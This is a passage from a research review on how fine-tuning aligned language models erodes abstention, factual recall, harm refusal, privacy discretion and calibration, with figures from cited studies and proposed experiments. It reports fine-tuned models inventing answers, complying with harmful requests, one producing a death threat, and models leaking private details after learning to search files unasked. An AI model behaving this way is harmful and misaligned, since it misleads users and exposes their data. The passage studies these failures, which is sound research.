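Shen and colleagues also varied the share of parameters they froze in SEAT, their method for preserving abstention. When they froze more parameters, activations on unseen questions moved less and the models generally abstained more, with the best result at 80% frozen. This links the movement of activations to lost abstention, but it fits either explanation, because a model whose parameters change less should keep more of both its internal signal and its ability to express that signal.

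### Evidence that the signal survives

Shi and colleagues looked for the signal directly by training a linear probe at each layer of their HotpotQA model to tell FalseQA's false-premise questions from its answerable ones. The probes had high AUROC in all layers. Probes that they trained on the starting model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model also scored highly. Full fine-tuning gave similar results to LoRA.

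Shi and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned model on examples that answer "I don't know" where appropriate. Its honesty score on FalseQA rose sharply within 60 gradient steps (updates to the parameters). They conclude that fine-tuning had left the model's awareness of its limits largely intact, since relearning it from scratch should take longer.

The probes had to find some signal, because this model still declined about 50% of the false-premise questions and 26% of the answerable ones. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, a model computes its output from its activations, so the activations must contain at least as much information about answerability as the output does. A stronger test would probe Shen and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models, which never abstained on the test questions, so their replies don't show whether a signal remains.

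FalseQA also tests whether a model recognizes false premises. For example, asking why human blood is colorless contradicts a fact the model has learned. A probe could detect that contradiction without detecting whether the model lacks an answer. The probe results may therefore not carry over to an ordinary question about a contract the model has never seen, which contains no such contradiction.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, come closer to measuring knowledge by labelling questions according to the model's own answers. They trained a probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, which they counted as known if the model answered correctly and unknown if it answered wrongly. For an activation x, the probe's confidence is its signed distance from the boundary between the two groups,

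d(x) = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖,

where training determines the vector w and the number b. A positive distance means that the probe expects a correct answer.

Known and unknown questions separated cleanly far from the boundary but overlapped near it. Part of this overlap may come from wrong labels, because a model can guess correctly without knowing the answer, or know the answer and fail only because of the format. Llama3-8B-Instruct was one of the two models An and colleagues studied and one of Shen and colleagues' starting models. Before fine-tuning, its final layer therefore contains at least a partial signal of what it knows. An and colleagues did not test whether this signal survives training on new facts.

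Probes can also pick up accidental differences between sets of questions. Itai and colleagues reduced this problem by changing only one phrase in each question. For example, they replaced *Pride and Prejudice* with the invented title *Starlight Reverie* in a question asking who wrote the novel. Directions derived from 64 such pairs had a larger effect on how often Qwen3-4B abstained than directions derived from unrelated sets of questions. FalseQA also uses paired questions, so accidental differences are less of a concern in Shi and colleagues' results.

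The transfer of probes from the starting model is weaker evidence that the signal's geometry survived than Shi and colleagues suggest. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes can transfer to a modified model even when the relevant direction has rotated. The paper studies probes for harmful requests in models trained on the outputs of reasoning models, but the same geometry applies to other probes. Suppose two groups of questions have equal spread in all directions and are 4 standard deviations apart along a probe's direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.998. If fine-tuning rotates the difference between their means by 60 degrees, the groups are still 2 standard deviations apart along the old direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

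The rapid recovery is also ambiguous, because a model can quickly learn to say "I don't know" more often without learning when to say it. Shi and colleagues' main comparison includes the same kind of recovery training, possibly with more steps than in the 60-step result. The next table gives the refusal gap before and after this training, in percentage points.

| Test set | After HotpotQA | After recovery training |
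|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 23 | 21 |
| NEC | 14 | 9 |
| RefuNQ | 17 | 32 |
| Known-Unknown Questions | 50 | 54 |
| SelfAware | 51 | 51 |

On FalseQA, the F1 score rose from 57% to 69%, but the refusal gap fell slightly because the model declined both kinds of question more often, by similar amounts. By the same calculation as before, it now declined about 86% of the false-premise questions and 65% of the answerable ones. On NEC, it declined about 98% of the questions about invented things and 89% of those about real ones. It became much more selective only on RefuNQ. Recovery training therefore did more to restore abstention than to restore the model's ability to abstain on the right questions.

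The experiment also lacks a comparison with a model that has no such signal. A recovery in 60 steps would be strong evidence that fine-tuning had left the signal in place if that model needed thousands of steps to abstain selectively, but weak evidence if it needed only 100.

### How both results could be correct

Fine-tuning could move all activations by a similar amount without changing their order. Suppose a model has an internal signal that averages 2 on unknown questions and −2 on known ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The model abstains whenever the signal is above zero. The table compares two ways fine-tuning could stop it from abstaining.

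| | Average on unknown questions | Average on known questions | Abstains on unknown questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2 | −2 | 98% | 0.998 |
| Signal shifted | −2 | −6 | 2% | 0.998 |
| Signal lost | −2 | −2 | 2% | 0.5 |

In the shifted model, a probe would work as well as before, because AUROC depends only on how the questions are ranked. But the activations have moved far enough to stop the model from abstaining, as Shen and colleagues' formula requires. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −4 would restore the original behavior, whereas no threshold could do so in the model that has lost its signal. The two models would behave almost identically, so we cannot tell them apart by abstention rates alone.

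The length of training may determine which of these happens. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language with known grammar rules, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the rules. The models soon stopped generating text with the omitted rules, but for much longer they could still interpret those rules earlier in a text and predict what followed. The internal representations broke down only after orders of magnitude more training.

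Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern in an eight-layer model trained on English and French. After fine-tuning on English alone, the model stopped producing French well before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after about that point. It recovered immediately when French was added back to the training data before the deterioration, but relearned French much more slowly when it was added afterwards. Fast recovery can therefore indicate that representations have survived, provided that the original ability comes back and not just a general habit. The pattern also appeared with English and Turkish, but two larger models for writing code showed it only in limited cases.

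Luo and colleagues explain the two speeds by how parameter changes accumulate. The optimizer they used moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate η at every step. If the training data keep pushing a parameter in the same direction, it moves a distance of about η · t after t steps. If the pushes vary at random, they partly cancel, and the distance grows only as η · √t. The number of steps needed to travel a distance D is therefore about

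D/η for consistent pushes, and (D/η)² for random ones.

Halving the learning rate should double the time before a behavior disappears but quadruple the time before its representations do. Measurements at three learning rates matched this prediction. In another experiment, the representations kept deteriorating at the same rate even after the researchers had largely removed the consistent push against the deleted rules.

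If abstention follows the same pattern, light fine-tuning would make a model admit ignorance less often, and only much longer training would damage the signal. Shi and colleagues' model could still be in the earlier stage. Shen and colleagues trained their models to near-perfect recall, which probably took many passes over the data, but it is unclear whether this was enough to reach the later stage. Luo and colleagues did not test abstention, and their step counts come from models far smaller than Llama3-8B.

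Other research suggests that fine-tuning first changes how a model expresses itself. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that supervised fine-tuning mainly changes a model's style and confidence, not where it stores facts, and that the final layers matter most for following instructions.

### Which experiment would decide

A decisive experiment would use a model that has completely stopped abstaining, such as Llama3-8B-Instruct after full fine-tuning on PISTOL. It would test questions of the same form, without obvious cues, some of which the original model answered correctly and some on which it abstained. Researchers could train probes on the middle layers of the original and fine-tuned models and compare how well they separate the two groups of questions. They should also test the original model's probe on the fine-tuned model, recording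 both the probe's AUROC and how far the average signal has moved.

PISTOL allows a well-controlled version of this test. Researchers could train the model on only half of the contracts. Questions about both halves would have the same form, and all the company names would be random, so the only systematic difference would be whether the model had learned the answers. If the model has a general signal of what it has learned, a probe trained on some contracts from each half should correctly classify the rest as seen or unseen in training.

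Even a successful probe would not show that the model can use this signal. To test that, researchers could combine the two models by running a question through the earlier layers of one and the later layers of the other. This is possible because fine-tuning does not change the size of the activation vectors. The two explanations predict opposite results on unknown questions:

| Earlier layers | Later layers | If only expression fails | If only the signal fails |
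|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Starting model | abstains | invents an answer |
| Starting model | Fine-tuned model | invents an answer | abstains |

The layers might not work well together, since fine-tuning adjusts them jointly. Shi and colleagues had a similar problem when they reset selected neurons to their values in the starting model. The average refusal gap was 33 points with the reset alone, and 43 points when they also corrected for the mismatch with the neurons they had not reset. Researchers would therefore need to check that each combined model still answers known questions correctly, because they could learn nothing about abstention from a model that fails on everything.

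Repeating the test throughout training would show whether the amount of training explains the disagreement. If it does, a model that combines the fine-tuned earlier layers with the original later layers should abstain at first and stop abstaining only after much longer training. With half the learning rate, that change should take about four times as many steps.

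## From lost abstention to hallucination

Fine-tuning can add to a model's false answers in two ways. The model may stop abstaining on questions it cannot answer, or it may forget facts and give wrong answers where it used to be right. A simple formula combines the two:

share of wrong answers = u · (1 − a) + k · f.

Here u is the share of questions whose answers the model does not know, a is its abstention rate on those questions, k is the share whose answers it does know, and f is the fraction of those answers that fine-tuning makes it forget.

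The table applies the formula to a test where the model knows 60% of the answers. The numbers are illustrative, but Shen and colleagues found abstention rates near 0.05 after fine-tuning, and Kaplan and colleagues found that a different model forgot about 15% of what it knew.

| | Starting model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate on unknown questions (a) | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Fraction of known answers forgotten (f) | 0 | 0.15 |
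| Wrong answers to unknown questions | 8% | 38% |
| Wrong answers to known questions | 0% | 9% |
| All wrong answers | 8% | 47% |

The model now answers 47% of the questions wrongly. Invented answers to questions it never knew make up 38 of those 47 points, up from 8 in the starting model. Lost abstention therefore accounts for 30 points of the 39-point rise, and forgetting for the other 9. This split depends on the test. With the same changes in a and f, forgetting would add more wrong answers than lost abstention if the model knew more than about 83% of the answers.

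The formula makes several simplifying assumptions:

- The model never guesses the answer to an unknown question correctly.
- Before fine-tuning, it answers every known question correctly and never over-refuses.
- Fine-tuning does not teach it the answer to any test question.
- When it forgets an answer, it always gives a wrong one instead of abstaining.

The last assumption leaves out a connection between the two failures, since abstention can also limit the wrong answers caused by forgetting. A model that has forgotten a fact could still admit not knowing it. If it did so as often as on other unknown questions, the second term would become k · f · (1 − a). With abstention still at 0.80, forgetting would add only 1.8 points of wrong answers instead of 9.

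### How learning new facts affects old ones

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of forgetting because gains and losses of facts partly cancel out. In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025), fine-tuning Google's Gemma 3 4B for factual recall cut its accuracy on 7,839 questions from 16.7% to 8.5%. The paper suggests forgetting as a possible cause, but it is impossible to tell from the two percentages alone which answers changed.

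Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, dealt with this by first sorting questions according to what the model knew. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model with only pre-training, and questions about facts such as where a place is or who founded a company. They put each question to the model with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. This gave four categories:

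| Category | Model's answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | most probable answer always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | most probable answer sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | correct only in some random samples | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | never correct | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

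They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data (epochs), when it had learned most of the known training examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples barely changed accuracy at that point. After 50 epochs, when the model had memorised the whole training set, including unknown examples clearly lowered accuracy.

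Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, found a similar difference in speed in an aligned model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They taught it the codes for 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. The model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn a code if at least one of 50 random samples had given the right code beforehand, and 11.4 epochs otherwise.

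Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect on accuracy with a linear formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples).

The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across the training sets and epochs. If half the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. With such a training set, accuracy did fall by 4.2 points, from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% at the end of training.

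Much of the loss was on facts the model had known well. Accuracy on highly known test questions dropped from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs when all the training facts were unknown, but stayed above 98% when all the training facts were highly known.

Unknown facts also reduced accuracy on seven kinds of question that were absent from the training data, though by less (a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3). Learning where one place is could make the model worse at naming the founder of an unrelated company. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to give ungrounded answers in general, as the behavior-cloning hypothesis holds. But accuracy could also have fallen because training damaged stored facts, including facts of kinds that the training questions didn't cover.

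They also replaced the answers to the unknown training examples with "I don't know". They report the share of test questions the model answered and its accuracy on those it answered. The next table converts these figures into shares of all test questions, for training sets in which half the examples were unknown.

| Training answers to unknown questions | Stage | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
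| True answers | early stop | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answers | 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | early stop | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

After relabelling, accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer stayed at 61.8% throughout, without the usual decline during long training. After 50 epochs, the model trained on relabelled data gave 40 points fewer wrong answers than the other model, and only about 4 points fewer correct ones. Long training on the true answers had raised wrong answers by only 4 points, so on this test abstention affected wrong answers far more than forgetting did. However, PaLM 2-S had no earlier abstention training, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of losing abstention, only what teaching it can achieve.

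### Why names matter for forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues used the same sorting method to study forgetting on its own. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts held out of training. Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it began to learn the unknown facts. A control model trained only on known facts ended at 96%, so fine-tuning in itself did not cause the forgetting.

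In two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points compared with the control. The drop was larger for facts that a model had known less reliably. On "maybe known" questions, the small model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%.

The researchers considered three explanations. If fine-tuning teaches a general habit of guessing, any unknown facts should do similar harm. If the model is running out of capacity to store facts, forgetting should grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about. If new facts interfere with similar old ones, the harm should depend on how closely the new names resemble familiar names.

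To separate these, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every invented fact in both cases. With a million facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points and the random identifiers by no more than 4. Changing the countries to invented names or random labels made little difference, so the effect came from the place names.

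They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens of a name-like place with random ones. Before any fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity to compare the model's activations for each kind of name with its activations for real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

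| Invented place name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Built from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this pattern by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory. Each name x has a vector k_x, called its key, and each answer y has a vector u_y. The memory is a matrix W that adds up one product of answer and key for every stored fact:

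W = Σ u_answer(x) · k_xᵀ, and the score of answer y for name x is u_yᵀ W k_x.

The model gives the answer with the highest score. When a training step teaches it that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of any answer y to the question about Milan changes by

η · ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩,

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average answer vector weighted by the model's current probabilities, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. The last factor is the overlap between the two names. If it is 0.7, Milan receives 70% of the push towards Greece that Bergadena receives. If it is zero, nothing happens to Milan.

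New facts push the model towards many different countries, so their effects on Milan partly cancel. The remaining disturbance grows roughly as η · √(S/d), where S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with Milan, and d is the length of the vectors. The model forgets Milan's country when this disturbance exceeds the lead that "Italy" had over the next-best answer. Facts the model knew less reliably are easier to forget because their correct answers had a smaller lead.

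The account correctly orders the four kinds of name, but the measured similarities do not fit it when the number of facts varies. A similarity of 0.45 for a million random identifiers gives an S of at least 200,000, while S cannot exceed 10,000 for 10,000 name-like places. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. This may be because all of a model's activations share a large component, which would make even unrelated names look similar. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative and use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting.

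### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Their main remedy, self-distillation, uses an earlier copy of the model as a reference:

1. Fine-tune the model for one epoch on known facts only, so that it learns the question format.
2. Freeze a copy of it.
3. Continue training on known and new facts, with a penalty on the KL divergence between the copy's predictions and the model's at each token of the training data.

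The table compares this with other methods on Qwen 2.5-1.5B.

| Method | New facts learned | Held-out facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier parameters | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| LoRA (rank 64) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Training only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Self-distillation reduced the loss from about 15 points to about 2 while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The penalty on parameter changes helped much less because it penalizes all changes equally, including those that do not affect old answers. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, applying the KL penalty to only the copy's 76 most likely tokens worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, but applying it to 76 random tokens did not help. The most likely tokens include the wrong answers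 that might become more probable than the correct one.

Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also prevented most of the forgetting, but only because the model learned almost no new facts. This method suits a developer who wants to teach a format or style. In the larger models, training all the attention layers was not restrictive enough, so the researchers had to train only one type of attention matrix.

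Both remedies also reduced forgetting when models were trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions. Ordinary fine-tuning ended just 2.6 points below the original model, so everyday instruction data may cause much less forgetting than a training set in which half the facts are new.

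*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) also locates the damage outside the attention layers. The researchers trained a small model with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people. Within a few hundred steps, it became much worse at recalling the original people, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the training data helped it recover but did not prevent the initial drop. The model's attention patterns barely changed, and a simple network with no attention layers showed the same behavior. This suggests the forgetting happens in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and store many of a model's facts.

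### What forgetting does not explain

Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. In terms of the formula at the start of this section, they measure f, the fraction forgotten, but not a, the abstention rate on unknown questions. Their results are therefore evidence against behavior cloning as a cause of forgetting, but they don't show whether the same training would make an aligned model stop saying "I don't know" about unfamiliar places.

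Shen and colleagues' experiments suggest that fine-tuning might reduce abstention even when the names in the training data overlap little with familiar ones. The company names in PISTOL, such as "Kbyymf SA", look random and should have little overlap, yet LoRA training on these contracts reduced abstention slightly more than training on invented authors with ordinary names. If overlap were what mattered, training on the invented authors should have reduced abstention more, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

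Interference could still explain lost abstention if unfamiliar names overlap with one another. The starting model responds to many unfamiliar names with an apology, and training on "Kbyymf SA" replaces that apology with an answer. The change could spread to other names that look equally unfamiliar. Researchers could test this by training an aligned model on random identifiers, then asking it about unknown places, some with random identifiers and some with ordinary-looking names. Abstention should fall less for the ordinary-looking names if interference is responsible, whereas a general habit of answering should reduce it for both.

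The remedies for forgetting may not protect abstention either. In self-distillation, the frozen copy is made after an epoch of training on questions that all have answers, so it may already have stopped abstaining. The penalty for diverging from that copy would then discourage abstention. Attention-only training keeps the model from learning new facts, but still teaches it that every question gets an answer. If that is enough to suppress abstention, avoiding new facts will not help.

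A model can also start inventing answers without being fine-tuned on unknown facts. During pre-training, Zucchet and colleagues regularly tested their model on 16,000 people who never appeared in its training data. The best prediction of such a person's birthplace gives each place a probability based on how common it is, and the model did this at first. Soon after it began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it began to make confident, wrong predictions about the unseen people. It was still less confident about them than about people it had seen, so some signal of unfamiliarity remained. If larger models behave the same way, they may already tend to invent answers before fine-tuning, which may only have to remove the abstention they learned in alignment training.

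Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Stick to What You Know* that unknown facts do suppress abstention. They split the answers in a set of human-written conversations into claims and tested which ones a pre-trained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, could consistently recall. They then built three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The model could consistently recall all the factual claims in the answers of one set, half of those in another and none of those in the third. After training a model on each set, they asked each model for biographies of 500 people.

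| Known claims in training answers | Biographies refused | Claims supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, so the content of the other answers must have caused most of the difference. Once half the claims were unknown, the model almost stopped refusing, as behavior cloning predicts. Unsupported claims also rose, from about 2,500 with only known claims to about 5,700 with only unknown ones. However, the answers with only known claims were also longer, averaging 16.5 claims compared with 12.6. More importantly, the starting model had no alignment training, so the experiment shows that unknown facts can stop a model from learning to abstain. Removing abstention that a model has already learned may not work in the same way.

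### Both failures in one model

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) measured lost abstention and forgetting in the same aligned model. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 21,036 questions based on DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. It answered 2,732 of them correctly every time, 3,931 sometimes, and 14,373 never. It declined to answer 3,189, or about 15%. The researchers then used LoRA to teach it between 1 and 3,000 of the unknown facts, in some runs adding 1 or 10 well-known facts for each new one. The table shows some of the results.

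| New facts taught | Known facts added per new fact | Questions still refused (3,189 before) | Well-known facts lost (of 2,732) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 758 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 153 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 409 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 709 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 314 |
| 500 | 10 | 0 | 1,134 |

Training on a single new fact removed about three quarters of the refusals, while the model completely lost only 5 of the 2,732 facts it had known well. Forgetting can't easily explain this collapse in abstention, since it happened before the model had forgotten much. Adding known facts to the training did not protect abstention. With one new fact and ten known ones, no refusals remained, which suggests that training on questions that all have answers can be enough to remove abstention.

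Few of the lost refusals turned into reliable knowledge. Pletenev and colleagues report what share of the newly learned facts the model had declined to give before fine-tuning. In the run with the most such facts, that share amounts to about 90 questions, out of nearly 3,200 lost refusals. The model may have answered some of the other questions correctly part of the time, but it probably answered most of them wrong.

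The study reports the two failures separately, but they can be roughly compared. After training on ten new facts alone, lost refusals amount to about 15% of all questions and completely forgotten facts to about 2%. With 500 new facts and ten known facts for each new one, complete forgetting rises to about 5%. A fact counts as completely forgotten only if the model went from always answering correctly to never doing so. A broader measure, which also includes facts the model answered less reliably, ranges from 0.05 to 0.25 across the runs. If this is a share of all questions, partial forgetting affected more questions than lost abstention did in most runs.

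The training was also unusually harsh. It used a high learning rate, and after one run on ten new facts the model answered "Alençon", a French town, in 9,393 cases. Gentler training might produce a different balance. However, the starting model seldom declined to answer even before this training. Even if all its refusals were on questions it could never answer, it declined at most 22% of those questions, perhaps partly because each prompt included four worked examples with answers. A model that declined 80% of them and then stopped abstaining would have added wrong answers on up to 55% of the whole test.

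## Which other alignment properties weaken under fine-tuning

In the first version of their paper, Shen and colleagues call admitting ignorance "a cornerstone of safety alignment". Developers teach it before release, in the same training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. The paper does not establish how fine-tuning affects the other aims of that training.

Researchers disagree about how closely abstention and harm refusal are related. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines it as refusing to answer a query, including because of potential harm. If fine-tuning weakens both for the same reason, a model that has started to comply with harmful requests has probably also started to invent answers. Otherwise, developers have to test for each separately.

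The evidence below comes from ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, except where the text says otherwise.

### Harm refusal

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. They suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may compete with that training.

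*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive recent test. The researchers fine-tuned eight aligned models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, producing 138 fine-tuned versions. They sent each version 288 harmful requests, and another language model judged the responses for compliance. The compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

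The training data made a large difference. The next table covers seven of the models. The researchers trained each one with LoRA three times on every dataset, using different random seeds.

| Training data | Content | Versions with a rise of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | general instructions and answers | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly | general instructions and answers | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca | programming instructions and answers | 15 of 21 |
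| GSM8K | school mathematics problems | 3 of 21 |
| MedQA | medical exam questions | 0 of 21 |

All three GSM8K cases came from OLMo-2-13B. Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before training. After training on the three instruction datasets, it complied with 34% to 59% when trained with LoRA and 54% to 84% when fully fine-tuned.

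*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after LoRA training on the mathematics dataset GSM8K. But in Cao and colleagues' experiments, the same model complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests after training on GSM8K or MedQA. The two studies may have differed in how long they trained the model or how they judged safety. Either way, developers cannot assume that training on mathematics data leaves harm refusal intact.

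Results also vary between runs. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with a different random seed, compliance typically changed by about 5 points, and in one case by 26. Testing a single fine-tuned model therefore does not reliably predict how another model trained the same way will behave.

Refusal rates can make a fine-tuned model look more or less harmful than it is, and they can mislead about abstention too. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that models trained on Alpaca complied with harmful requests more often than they gave harmful replies, because a reply can be safe without being a refusal. A model that still refuses most requests can also behave worse when it does answer. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini produced a death threat in one reply after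 training on Dolly, but found no such behavior in the original model.

Whether the training data contains refusals seems to matter for harm refusal, as it does for abstention. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20,000 Alpaca examples and scored its replies to harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). The average score was 2.37. It fell to 1.48 when they added 150 randomly chosen safety examples to the training data, and to 0.57 when they added 1,000. Too many safety examples made the model also reject harmless requests. These figures compare only fine-tuned models, so they don't measure how much harm refusal the Alpaca training removed.

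### What changes inside a model that refuses less

A model might comply with harmful requests because it no longer recognises them as harmful, or because it recognises them and answers anyway. Researchers disagree over the same two explanations for why models stop abstaining. Cao and colleagues have much better evidence on harm refusal.

They trained linear probes on each aligned model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They did this at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that marks the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. The model computes the first word of its reply at this second point.

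To measure how far apart a probe places the two kinds of request, they used

d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation,

and divided the fine-tuned model's d′ by the aligned model's. A result of 1 means that fine-tuning left the separation unchanged. The table shows the medians.

| Where the probe reads | Versions that kept refusal | Versions that refused less |
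|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| End of the chat template | 0.87 | 0.38 |

At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before fine-tuning in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. Just before the reply, the model's representations of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones. Versions whose compliance had risen more had lost more of the separation between the two at that point.

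Individual requests followed the same pattern. They were scored on a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one. After Alpaca training, the score of a request for tools to collect email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01 at the end of the template, and the model complied. At the end of the request itself, the score rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.90. The score of a request about stealing personal information did not drop at either point, and the model still refused it.

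Some of this loss is not specific to harm. In the versions that refused less, a probe for request length also kept only 0.58 of its original separation at the end of the template. The near-perfect results at the end of the request depend partly on the test data, since the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other sources, these versions kept 0.84 of the separation at the end of the request and 0.46 at the end of the template, a smaller but still clear contrast. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change before the reply causes the loss of refusal.

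Other studies broadly agree. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that turns recognition of harm into refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that audio models also kept detecting harmful content after harmless fine-tuning but refused it less.

Cao and colleagues' result may explain the dispute over abstention. Shen and colleagues based their argument on activations at the last token, where known and unknown questions had become hard to separate. In Cao and colleagues' models, the distinction between harmful and harmless requests would also have seemed to be fading if measured only at the last token, although it was intact a few tokens earlier. The signal of ignorance could be more fragile than the signal of harm, however, because the wording of a harmful request usually reveals the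 harm, while an ordinary unknown question contains no such cue.

### Discretion with private information

An assistant with access to someone's email and files must judge what it may share and with whom. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can damage this judgement while barely affecting the model's refusal of harmful requests.

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini were trained on 3,000 examples from each of three datasets: conversations about emotional situations, customer support exchanges and GSM8K math problems. The models were then tested on PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios in which an assistant must decide whether to share personal details. Relative to the original models, accuracy fell by 20% to 24% after the emotional conversations and by 17% to 19% after the customer support data, but by less than 2% after GSM8K. On AgentHarm, which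 tests whether a model carries out openly malicious tasks, the scores of the models trained on conversations and customer support changed by at most 2%, so a developer who tested only harm refusal would have missed the decline in privacy protection.

In a controlled experiment, Goel and colleagues wrote 3,000 office requests, each with two equally useful replies that were both appropriate for a personal assistant. In one version the assistant looked through emails and files on its own initiative, and in the other it asked the user for permission first. Training on the first version cut accuracy on PrivacyLens by an average of 70% across the models, while training on the second cut it by less than 1.5%. This suggests that the models copied a habit of using whatever information was available and applied it where it did not belong. The behavior-cloning account explains lost abstention in the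 same way.

### Calibration

A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The model may state its confidence as a number in its answer, or researchers may compute it from the model's probabilities or from the agreement between several of its answers.

*BaseCal* (2026) summarises evidence that post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, tends to make models overconfident. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines supervised fine-tuning for particular tasks, comparing twelve confidence scores before and after training six models on translation, reading comprehension and mathematics. All twelve scores are computed, rather than stated by the model in words.

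The study measures how well each score ranks answers by quality. It discards answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. The area under this curve gives the prediction-rejection ratio:

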